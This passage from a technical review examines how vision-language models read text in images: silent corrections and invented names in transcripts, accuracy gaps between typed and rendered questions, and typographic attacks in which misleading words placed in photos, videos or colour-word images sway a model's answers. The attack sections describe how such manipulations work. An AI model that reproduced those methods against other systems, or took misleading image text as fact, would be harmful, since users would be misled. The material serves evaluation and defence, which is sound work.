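A prompt that asks for literal copying helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues warned two models that the page might contain typos or random characters and told them not to fix anything. Scrambling words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate by 2.04 points without the warning and 1.07 points with it. For Qwen3.5-4B, the increases were 1.48 and 1.04 points. These figures are comparable only with each other, because the increases without the warning were smaller than in the main test. The warning also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29%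 to 0.66%, so it is most useful when exact wording matters and the page probably contains mistakes.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* shows why one successful run isn't enough to tell whether a model copies text or corrects it. The 2026 study describes a student who wrote "3 + 2 = 6". GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the answer three times and silently corrected the mistake on the third run. Telling the model not to correct errors stopped this in repeated runs on the same answer, but unwanted corrections still occurred elsewhere.

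### Low error rates can hide invented text

The altered pages above were fully legible. Real archives also contain faded, blotted and missing text, which gives a model more opportunity to invent something. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct events.

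VLMs did best on the usual scores. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract, but Qwen's mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages.

Qwen corrected misspellings inconsistently. It changed "avejas" to the correct "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes", unchanged. So one misspelling in a transcript doesn't show that the model preserved the others. docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, but it misread some letters.

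VLMs also added names to lists of people and replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, often where the original was clearly legible. Like the "Hazelnut" missing from the menu, these mistakes barely affect the character error rate. Gardella and colleagues show through examples that a transcription with a low error rate can still contain invented content, but they don't count how often this happened.

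Gardella and colleagues compared VLMs on one unreadable patch. Systems that accepted a prompt were instructed to preserve spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text. Most of the VLMs still produced words for the patch, and different models produced different words, which is good evidence that the words didn't come from the image. Comparing two models on a doubtful passage may therefore expose some inventions, but agreement doesn't prove that the text is there, since both models may predict the same word.

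Testing whether a model invents text it can't read requires different images from testing whether it silently corrects misspellings, because a model could copy every legible misspelling and still fill in a hidden digit. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test with blurred or partly hidden text on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, where the model has to recognise which characters it can't read.

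### Correcting spelling on request

A model that corrects text without being asked may still be a poor proofreader. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) tested models on real photographs of English and Chinese text, some with spelling mistakes. GPT-4o noticed a problem in 48.1% of the misspelt images and fixed every error in 26.4%. In a smaller comparison with 50 misspelt images, it fully corrected 16 and people corrected 41, though only one person per language took part. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have changed.

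About 99% of the images GPT-4o flagged did contain a mistake, so its main problem was missing errors. Silent correction during reading could be one reason, because a model that reads "recieved" as "received" has no error left to report. That probably isn't the main reason for every model, though. When Liang and Zhang told Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write out the text before looking for errors, its score for correcting individual words rose from 33.1 to 45.0 out of 100. If the transcript had removed most of the errors, the score should have fallen.

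The two findings are compatible because the tasks are different. During transcription, a model may replace a word simply because another is more likely, without detecting an error, and the replacement can be wrong, as with "eepetadr". A proofreader has to check every word, recognise the mistakes, find the intended words and leave everything else alone. Silent correction is common enough to damage a record, but it is much too rare to clean one up, since even olmOCR, which had a high share of corrections among its errors, left most scrambled words unchanged.

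### When rewriting matters

If a model changes "recieved" to "received", someone who only wants the gist of a letter loses nothing, and the letter may be easier to find in a search. But a teacher marking a spelling test needs to see the mistake. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) includes a similar case in mathematics, in which a model invented a correct answer when it read a student's rotated page. Courts and archives also need the original spelling when a mistake helps to identify a writer or a document.

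A model may replace an unusual name with a common one that differs by a single letter, and either looks plausible in a transcript. A random product code has no familiar word for the model to substitute, but it also gives no context to help with an unclear letter. Lee and colleagues asked for ten-character product codes from 150 real PDFs. Methods that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median score of 93.5%, against 68.6% for small VLMs that worked directly from the images. Claude may account for some of that gap, since the direct models had to find the codes themselves. Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8% without Claude's help.

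On a computer screen, a correction can change what a command does. If a folder contains both "reprot.txt" and "report.txt", an agent that reads the first as the second may delete the wrong file. Web addresses carry a similar risk because a fraudulent address may differ from the real one by a single letter. When the exact characters are available from the file system or the web page, software should use those instead of the model's transcript. For scanned pages, a tester can run a classical OCR program alongside the VLM and have a person check every name, number and code where the two disagree.

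## Comparing text in an image with the same text typed in

The modality gap is a model's accuracy on typed text minus its accuracy on an image of the same text. The gap alone doesn't show what went wrong.

One problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, describes a dance class of 20 students. It asks what percentage take hip-hop if 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. Four students take contemporary and four of the remaining 16 take jazz, which leaves 12, or 60%, in hip-hop. A model that misreads 25% as 75% will answer 20%. A model that reads all the numbers correctly but subtracts 20% and 25% from 100% will answer 55%. An accuracy score counts both answers as wrong, so the tester has to present the question in other ways to tell the two mistakes apart.

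### Five ways to present one question

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions in five input modes:

1. Typed text: the model receives the whole question as text.
2. Image only: software renders the question and the instructions in black on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels, and the model receives nothing else.
3. Typed instruction with image: the question is still in the image, but a typed prompt tells the model to answer it and how to format the answer.
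4. One pass: a typed prompt tells the model to write out the text in the image and then solve the problem, all in one reply.
5. Two passes: the model only transcribes the image. A second prompt then gives it the transcript as typed text, without the image.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that five of the models solved.

| Input mode | InternVL3-8B | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Pixtral-12B |
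|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 78.01 | 95.83 | 93.56 | 95.07 | 3.79 |
| Image only | 42.53 | 96.51 | 30.71 | 94.92 | 8.11 |
| Typed instruction with image | 49.51 | 85.14 | 39.58 | 4.47 | 4.93 |
| One pass | 0.00 | 77.86 | 17.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two passes | 87.87 | 68.16 | 94.77 | 96.13 | 55.12 |

InternVL3-8B solved 78.01% of the problems from typed text and 42.53% from images, a gap of 35.48 points. But when given its own transcripts of those images, it solved 87.87%. The transcripts must have contained nearly everything it needed, so misread letters can't explain the gap.

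Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, write this comparison as a sum:

typed − image = (typed − transcript) + (transcript − image)

The first bracket is the accuracy the model loses by working from its own transcript instead of the original text. The second is the further accuracy it loses by working directly from the image. For InternVL3-8B, the total loss is 35.48 = −9.86 + 45.34. The first bracket is negative because the model did better with its transcripts than with the original text, an odd result that I return to below.

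Lau and colleagues applied this method to MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. They ran each condition three times.

| Model | Typed | Own transcript | Image | Typed − transcript | Transcript − image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
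| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

All four models did about as well with their own transcripts as with the original text, but worse with the image. Shi found the same pattern with questions about short passages.

Larger and newer models have a gap too, especially on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% with typed text and 77.8% with images, and Gemma4-31B scored 76.1% and 66.0%. On MATH-500, each model scored less than three points lower with images. This comparison covers only typed text and images, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from misread formulas or chemical names.

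### Which scores reflect the answer format?

The sum is meaningful only if each score measures what it is supposed to. For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, the sum is −0.68 = 27.67 − 28.35. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-5.2 loses about 28 points by reading badly, then gains them all back by looking at the image. More likely, something went wrong in the two-pass test, since the model solved 96.51% of the problems directly from the same images.

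Several other scores in the first table are too low to be explained by poor reading or reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.92% of the problems when the instruction was in the image and 4.47% when it was typed, although the images were otherwise nearly the same. InternVL3-8B scored 0.00% in the one-pass test on ARC, a set of 1,172 school science questions, most of which have four options. Random guessing would get about 290 right, so a model that gets none right is probably not giving its answers in a form that the scoring software accepts.

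The prompts told models to put only the final answer between two tags, and the software looked for the answer there. Sun and colleagues also limited most replies to 1,024 tokens, and one-pass replies to 4,096. A model could get no credit because it left out the tags, stopped after the transcript or reached the token limit. They conclude that transcribing and solving in one reply doesn't come naturally to current models. That may be true, but the scores of zero are poor evidence for it unless someone checks the replies.

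Typed scores can be unreliable too. Pixtral-12B solved 3.79% of the problems when they were typed in, but 55.12% when it was given its own transcripts of them. A transcript can't contain more of the problem than the original does, so the model must have responded differently to some detail of the prompt or layout. Since such details changed the score by 51 points between two typed versions of the same problems, they may also explain part of a gap between typed text and images.

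The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's drop from 96.51% to 85.14% when the instruction was typed. Its image-only score shows that it could read and solve the problems. A tester would have reported a modality gap of more than 10 points after running only the version with a typed instruction, but no gap after running only the image version. It is therefore worth counting replies without a usable answer separately and reading a sample of the wrong answers.

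### Do models reason less when the text is in an image?

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models writing out less reasoning when they get an image. In one GSM8K problem, Marissa has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Qwen3-VL-8B worked through the typed version and correctly answered that she must walk the rest at 6 miles per hour. When given the problem as an image, it wrote only "12".

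They report that replies were 5 to 19 times shorter with images, but this range comes from two models. Qwen3-VL-8B's average fell from 618 characters to 32, and Pixtral's from 115 to 23. The appendix also gives 618 characters as the length of the reply about Marissa, so the 618-character average may come from a single example. InternVL3.5-8B, which is newer than InternVL3-8B, scored 95.30% on GSM8K whether the problems were typed or shown as images.

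Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 of the models' errors by type. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed each proposed change and grouped the results. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with typed text and 16.7% with images. The share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. Sun and colleagues infer that images leave the model's knowledge and logic intact but make it skip the steps that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

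The shares alone don't show that, because they are percentages of errors, not questions. Qwen3-VL-8B got 6.4% of the typed GSM8K problems wrong and 69.3% of the image versions, nearly 11 times as many, so a type of error whose share stayed the same would still have become nearly 11 times as common. The categories are also uncertain. In a check on 50 errors, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human label 75% of the time, and Sun and colleagues say that factual and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart.

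They also found only a weak correlation, 0.238, between a model's transcription errors and its accuracy. (The appendix gives it as −0.238, the expected sign, since more errors should mean lower accuracy.) But each data point is one model's result on one dataset, so the correlation mixes easy and hard datasets. A model can read GPQA perfectly and still score low because the science is difficult, which weakens the correlation whether or not reading matters.

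A better test compares reading and answering on the same question, as Lau and colleagues did with Qwen3-VL-8B on MATH-500. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly. It answered 144 wrong from the images, and its transcript was correct for 133 of those, or 92.36%. The image plays a smaller role than this percentage suggests, because the model also got about 122 of the typed problems wrong. Most of the 133 may simply be problems it can't solve. Misreading also mattered when it happened, since the model got 11 of the 16 badly transcribed problems wrong.

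### Longer replies that are still less accurate

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often write more when they read text as an image, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues describe. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave five models long articles, either as text or as images, with multiple-choice questions about them. The four general-purpose models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much when they read the images, but were still less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 88.22%, even though its transcripts of the images contained 98.7% of the words.

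On questions that a model answered correctly from both the image and the typed text, at least 74% of the extra writing came before the model settled on its final answer. In the 10% of cases where Qwen's reasoning grew most, the model changed its answer an average of 5.8 times with images and 0.5 times with text. When Ge gave another model, Kimi-K3, its own transcript as text, its accuracy and reasoning length returned to about their levels for typed text.

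So shorter replies can't be the general cause of the modality gap. Lau and colleagues also report that the gap remained after they checked for differences in reply length. Ge suggests that text in an image is harder to use, and that a model without a reasoning phase answers quickly and less well, while a reasoning model writes more. This explanation would fit both results, but the studies differ in their models, tasks and images, and nobody has tested it directly. Shi found little or no gap in reasoning models, but used short passages, whereas Ge's articles average about 5,900 tokens.

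### Training a model on its own typed solutions

If a model can solve a typed problem but not an image of it, its solutions to typed problems can serve as training data. Sun and colleagues had each model solve typed training problems and kept the solutions with correct final answers. They trained each model to write the same solutions when given the problems as images. They call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own output. They left the image encoder unchanged, and training on about 7,000 GSM8K examples took around two hours on one GPU.

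Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, while its typed score rose from 93.56% to 94.09%, so the gap shrank from 62.85 points to 1.37. Training only the image encoder instead raised the image score to 85.29%. In another variant that trained both parts, leaving in the solutions with wrong answers lowered the score by only 1.29 points. The model apparently learned mostly to write out its working, since many of the details could be wrong without much harm.

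But the training examples also teach the model to follow the instruction and use the right answer format. After InternVL3-8B was trained on GSM8K, its image-only score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 33.93% to 68.00%. Before any training, it already scored 69.09% on the same questions when the instruction was typed, so most of the improvement could come from learning to follow an instruction inside the image.

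Sun and colleagues advise users to ask for step-by-step reasoning when they send images, but they didn't test how well this works. A tester could easily check by giving each question as text and as an image, once with a request for full working and once with a request for the answer alone. If the gap disappears when the model shows the same amount of working for both versions, shorter replies probably caused it. If the gap remains, the model has more trouble using the text in the image, whatever the length of its reply.

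Lau and colleagues tried a different kind of training. They collected problems that a model solved as text but not as images, had it attempt them repeatedly from the images, and rewarded correct, properly formatted answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. As a control, they ran the same training with typed problems, which raised the score to 79.3%, so nearly three quarters of the gain didn't depend on training with images. Training with images made more difference on MathVerse, which contains geometry diagrams. It raised the score from 54.5% to 65.8%, compared with 57.5% after training with typed problems.

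### Fonts, resolution and highlighting

The modality gap also depends on how the tester draws the text. Sun and colleagues tried a standard font, a monospaced font, inverted colours and a font that imitates handwriting. The choice of font or colour changed accuracy by up to 47 points. The handwriting font caused most of the drop, while inverted colours and monospaced letters made little difference. The size of the effect is a reason to name the font in a report, though switching between two ordinary printed fonts may not change the results much.

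Most models kept their accuracy when Sun and colleagues halved the resolution, but became much less accurate at lower resolutions. Clavié and Brand (2025), in *TIL*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well with A4 pages at 72 and 300 pixels per inch. These results are compatible if resolution matters mainly near the limit of legibility. At 72 pixels per inch, capitals in 12-point type are about 8 pixels high, which is above the smallest readable size that Vohra and Xu measured on small clean images.

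Emphasis can affect a model's answer even when every word is legible. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes tests in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Models transcribed the passages almost perfectly but used them differently when they were rendered as images than when they were typed. Changing the colour of the whole passage had little effect, while highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger one. Copying a highlighted page into a plain text prompt therefore removes formatting that may affect the answer.

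### Why did page images beat typed papers?

In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 did much better with images than with typed text. It correctly answered 51.92% of the questions in QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, when given the papers as typed text, and 77.25% when given images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models are trained on many real documents and so read them better than artificial images of text.

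A simpler possibility is that the typed version lacked information the model needed, because it leaves out the figures and tables on the pages. Sun and colleagues say they removed questions that depend on these, but a table in their appendix lists the same scores under questions that do depend on them. One of the two descriptions must be wrong, and this explanation works only if it is the first.

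Even that wouldn't explain the whole difference. With the papers rendered as plain text in images, the score was 70.47%, still 18.55 points higher than with typed text. Those images had neither the figures nor the look of a real page, so most of the 25-point advantage probably comes from a problem with the typed test, such as software that cut long papers short. The published scores don't show what the problem was.

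Ge's results also show no large advantage for images. On all 1,451 questions in the QASPER test set, Kimi-K3 scored 60.1 with typed text and 60.4 with images, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 58.5 and 57.8. These scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so they aren't comparable with Sun and colleagues' percentages.

The paper's other test with real pages, which used Wikipedia screenshots, is inconclusive. It has only 100 questions, and the table lists 71.69 as both the accuracy and the word-overlap score for GPT-5.2 on images, which is probably a copying mistake.

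### What changes when only part of the question is in the image

People usually type their question and attach a document. Clavié and Brand designed their ReadBench test to match this, turning passages and answer options into images but leaving questions and instructions as text. On inputs shorter than a page, most of the nine models they tested were slightly less accurate than with text alone, with larger losses on harder questions. All of them lost much more accuracy on inputs of several pages.

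Different models usually failed on different questions. Of the questions that produced a mismatch between text and image in at least one model, more than a third did so in only one, and none did so in more than seven. Each model may have its own weaknesses in reading images, but a model can also give different answers to the same typed question. Asking each typed question twice would show how many mismatches are due to chance.

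The loss can almost disappear when only a few words are in images. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) mainly studied questions in which a picture of a thing replaces its name. As a control, they also replaced the name with an image of the written words. The table shows accuracy on their selection of MMLU questions.

| Model | Typed | Words as images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
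| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 87.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 69.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 29.7 | 20.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 |

The last two models fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. In another control, Hua and colleagues kept the full typed question and added blank white images. No model's accuracy changed by more than one point, so extra visual tokens alone don't explain the losses.

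For six of the nine models, reading a few words from images lowered scores by less than two points. These questions are a much easier test than Sun and colleagues' image-only mode, because the model still receives the instruction and most of the question as text. The result doesn't show how the same models would do with a full page.

When a question appears only in an image and nothing is typed, a model may not treat it as a question. In *VoQA*, An, Jiang and colleagues placed questions over photographs like watermarks and gave models only the resulting image. One photograph of roadworks had the question "Where will these things eventually be seen?" LLaVA described the roadworks, while DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny repeated the question word for word without answering it. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had read the question correctly and may have been able to answer it, but didn't treat the text as a request.

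All seven models did worse on these images than when they received the photograph and a typed question. Prompting them to find and answer the question helped somewhat. Adding a transcript from a separate OCR program helped more, but didn't restore the usual accuracy. An and colleagues point out that the transcript can include unrelated words from the background. Training models to restate the question before answering worked better than training them on answers alone, which often left them repeating the question or giving irrelevant answers.

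A low score on an image-only test can therefore reflect a third problem besides misreading and poor reasoning. A tester can check for it by typing "Answer the question in the image" and changing nothing else. A failure that this sentence fixes doesn't matter much to someone who only wants a model to answer typed questions about documents.

### Rendering long text as images to save tokens

Some developers convert long text into images because a page can take fewer visual tokens than text tokens. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) cites about 97% correct transcription with up to ten times fewer tokens. But a good transcript doesn't guarantee good answers, as *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) also notes. Ge's savings were also much smaller. With letters large enough to limit the loss of accuracy, the four general-purpose models needed 1.13 to 1.97 times fewer input tokens and lost about 2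 to 5 points on the questions about long articles. Qwen lost almost 12 points when Ge compressed its input 2.41 times. The longer reasoning also costs money. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, Qwen and GLM-5.3-Flash cost at least 17% more to run with images than with text, while Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek cost 10% to 15% less. The loss of accuracy can also grow with length. On questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek fell only from 93.3% to 90.7%, but Kimi-K3 fell from 96.0% to 77.7%, although images cut its cost by about a third.

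## Testing whether text nobody asked about changes the answer

Suppose a model is asked the color of a blue van in a photograph, and it answers "red." The van has "Redline Couriers" on its side. The words may have caused the mistake, but the model may also have misjudged the paint in poor light. To find out, a tester needs to ask the same question about a second photograph that is identical except that the side of the van is blank. If the model answers "blue" for the blank van and "red" for the lettered one, the words probably changed the answer.

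One pair of photographs proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a tester has 100 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Right with the words | Wrong with the words |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the words | 75 | 15 |
| Wrong without the words | 3 | 7 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. The 12-point drop understates the effect, because the result changed for 18 vans, 15 from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The drop also doesn't show why the answers changed. If the model gave the colour in the company's name in 12 of the 15 new mistakes, the meaning of the words is the likely cause. The attack success rate is the share of answers that match the misleading word. The tester should compute it for the blank vans too, because a model will sometimes give that answer without seeing the word.

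Two controls are easy to add. The first is a third photograph with "Harbour Couriers" in the same lettering. This text hides just as much paint without naming a colour, so it shows how much of the drop comes from lettering of any kind. The second is to ask about each blank van twice, which shows how many answers change by chance.

Text in an image can affect the answer even if the model never mentions it. If a model is asked the color of an object with "Redline" lettered on it and replies "red", the reply doesn't show whether the answer came from the lettering or the paint, so searching the output for "Redline" will miss the effect. Asking the model afterwards whether the text mattered isn't reliable either, because it writes that explanation in a separate run.

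### Colour words in the wrong ink

The Stroop test, named after J. Ridley Stroop's 1935 experiments, is psychology's classic version of this test. People see a colour word in a different colour, such as RED in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match.

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on 100 images of colour words. They drew ten words in each of ten inks, so the word and the ink agreed in 10 images and conflicted in 90. They asked several older open models, "What color is the word in this image?" On the conflicting images, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, InstructBLIP gave it 28.9% of the time, and LLaVA gave it 54.4% of the time.

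The question is ambiguous, since "the color of the word" can mean the ink color or the color that the word names. Teker and colleagues chose the wording because it is ambiguous, but they counted an answer as correct only if it included the ink color. A model that answers "red" to RED in blue ink may have taken the question to be about the named color. In a Stroop test, the experimenter avoids this ambiguity by telling people to name the ink color.

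The wording of the prompt made a large difference to Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy. When told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, the model gave the correct colour for 31.1% of the images in which the two conflicted. With a shorter prompt that just asked for the ink colour of the text, it scored 60.0%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the written word in the prompt may draw the model's attention to it.

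That explanation rests on one model and two prompts that also differ in other ways, and the results for nine further prompts don't support it well. A prompt to name "the color of the ink, not the written word" scored 45%, higher than three prompts that never mentioned the written word (24%, 31% and 37%). The best prompt, "What is the color of the letters in this picture?", scored 97%. The short prompt, repeated word for word, scored 58% this time, so differences of a few points mean little. An appendix also reports that the model's answers matched the word 97% of the time and the ink only 13%, but not which prompt was used.

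The model could often name the ink color, but whether it did depended on small changes in wording. To show that a warning helps or harms, a tester should try several versions of the prompt with the warning and several without it.

### The question inside the image

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*What Color Is the Text?*, 2025) put the question in the image too. Each image contained the question "What color is the text?" in black and the name of one colour printed in another, non-black colour. The typed prompt only told the model to answer the question in the image. For comparison, they also tested the models with the question typed in the prompt instead of shown in the image. The table shows how often six of the 16 models answered with the written word when the colour it named was similar to the colour it was printed in.

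| Model | Question typed | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% |

All 16 models gave the written word more often when the question was in the image. When the colours were clearly different, this error nearly disappeared in the strongest models (4.5% of answers for GPT-5.2 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Flash), but Qianfan-VL-8B still gave the written word 80.5% of the time.

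A model that misjudges a shade might give the written name by accident. Zhao and colleagues checked this by turning the text upside down, which leaves the ink unchanged but makes the word harder to read. GPT-5.2's rate for similar shades fell from 25.0% to 2.0%, so the legible word caused most of these answers. Gemini 3 Flash's rate didn't fall (17.5%), perhaps because it could still read the text. In one of its reasoning traces on flipped text, it described turning the letters the right way round.

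Accuracy is hard to interpret in this test. On similar shades, it was about 10% or lower for nearly every model, whether the question was typed or in the image, because the images use 59 colour names such as "denim" and "bronze", and the scoring counts "blue" as wrong for denim. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the names into 11 basic colours, average accuracy rose from 6.3% to 38.4%, and models still gave the written colour 21.6% of the time. They also looked separately at the images for which a model had named the exact colour when the question was typed. When the question was in the image, the models gave the written word for 51.9% of these. But there were only 14 to 23 such images for each model and difficulty level, and the confidence interval is 35% to 67%.

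This question is also ambiguous. It appears in the image as black text, so "the text" could mean either the question or the coloured word. Zhao and colleagues argue that the wording must be clear, since models rarely gave the written word when the same question was typed. But the image then contained only the coloured word, with no other text to confuse it with. A model that took "the text" to mean the question would answer "black" rather than the colour the word names, so this ambiguity would explain low accuracy better than it explains why models answered with the written word.

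Models might also answer with the word because the image contains both a question about colour and the name of a colour, and they take the name for the answer. An and colleagues found that models often fail to treat a question in an image as a request, which could be a related problem. Writing a neutral sentence in the image and typing the question would show whether the extra text matters or only where the question appears.

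Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned three open models about this kind of conflict. On the easier images, InternVL3.5-8B's word answers fell from 66.0% to 9.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 9.5%. The share of answers that named a different wrong colour, or no colour that the scoring recognised, rose from 30.5% to 81.0%. Some of these may be reasonable, such as "blue" for denim. Even so, a tester who counted only word answers would conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

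### How often do models mention the word?

Most of the tests in this section accept only an option letter or a short answer, so they can't measure how often a model mentions irrelevant text without being asked. The nearest figure comes from Teker and colleagues, who found that BLIP-2 named both the written word and the ink color in 31.1% of the images where the two conflicted, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". The question was about the word, though, so these mentions weren't entirely unprompted.

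A model can mention the word and still be influenced by it. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash identified a partly covered word as a Stroop trap in its written reasoning, but the word still influenced its answer. A tester can allow free-form answers to the van question and record separately, for each pair of photographs, whether the model mentioned the company name and whether its answer changed.

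### Objects and text in the same scene

Colour words are an extreme case, because the word is the only thing in the picture. In ordinary photographs, a model also has to read text when the question requires it, so a test that only rewards ignoring words would give full marks to a model that can't read. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, a benchmark that uses the same images to test both reading text and ignoring it.

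They started with the photographs and text questions in TextVQA. Another dataset, Open Images, labels the objects in the same photographs, so they could add a question about an object. They then made versions of each photograph with a misleading word and asked both kinds of question with and without it. One photograph shows an iMac:

| Question | Word added | Correct answer with or without it |
|---|---|---|
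| Which object is present: lobster, camera, computer monitor or remote control? | Remote control | Computer monitor |
| What is the name of this monitor? | dell | iMac |

With the added words, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "remote control" to the first question and "Dell" to the second.

For object questions, the added word is always one of the three wrong options. These come from a hierarchy of object types and have three levels of difficulty. For a traffic sign, "fire hydrant" is closely related, "house" is more distant and "boy" is more distant still. For text questions, the added word is a plausible but wrong answer that a language model wrote. The software never placed a word over existing text, and for text questions it also kept the word away from the text that a model had to read.

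The test set has 3,166 photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each model, averaged over the difficulty levels.

| Model | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Text, clean | Text, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
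| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

Every model lost much more accuracy on object questions than on text questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 96.9% to 65.9% on object questions. It scored 71.5% with the words most distant in meaning, 68.2% with the middle group and 58.0% with the closest. RIO-Bench has no version with a neutral word, so some of the drop could come from adding any word. But the three groups have the same range of fonts, sizes and positions, so the 13.5-point gap between the most distant and the closest words must come mostly from their meaning.

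The "clean" photographs also contain text, which is why they were chosen for TextVQA. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of adding a word that names a wrong answer, and the ordinary text in the photographs may have influenced some of the clean answers.

### Real photographs and newer models

RIO-Bench uses software to add words to its images, and the words can look pasted on. SCAM contains photographs of objects with a misleading word physically placed in the scene, along with synthetic versions of the same attacks. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four VLMs on SCAM's 1,162 image-question pairs. The table gives their accuracy with the misleading word present.

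| Model | Word added by software | Word physically in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 86.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 99.1% |

The real words did no more damage than the artificial ones, and clearly less for two models, but their effect was still noticeable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the real photographs rose from 89.7% to 98.6% when Lu and colleagues applied their remedy, which replaces the misleading text.

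Despite its near-perfect score, GPT-4.1-mini doesn't always ignore irrelevant text. Its accuracy was only 54.8% on another set, in which a VLM had written misleading text to suit each picture. InternVL3.5-8B scored 4.5% on the same set, far below what it would get by guessing among a few options. A model that looks safe when tested with a single wrong noun can therefore still fail when the text fits the question better.

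Newer Gemini models show a similar contrast. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading on-screen text to videos and measured how often a model gave the answer the text suggested.

| Model | Visual questions in MMA-Bench | Questions in WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.53% | 41.01% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.60% | 56.72% |

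On the unaltered videos, the models gave these wrong answers to at most 0.15% of the MMA-Bench questions and about 10% of the WorldSense questions. The text therefore had little effect on the MMA-Bench answers and a very large effect on the WorldSense answers.

WorldSense is harder, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 97.25% of the visual MMA-Bench questions correctly on the unaltered videos but 69.27% of the WorldSense questions. A model that can't work out the answer from the video may rely more on a hint. The formats also differ, since WorldSense offers a few options while MMA-Bench has 49 possible labels. If misleading text rarely changes a newer model's answers to simple object questions, that is therefore weak evidence that it won't change the model's answers to harder ones.

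### Prompting and training against misleading text

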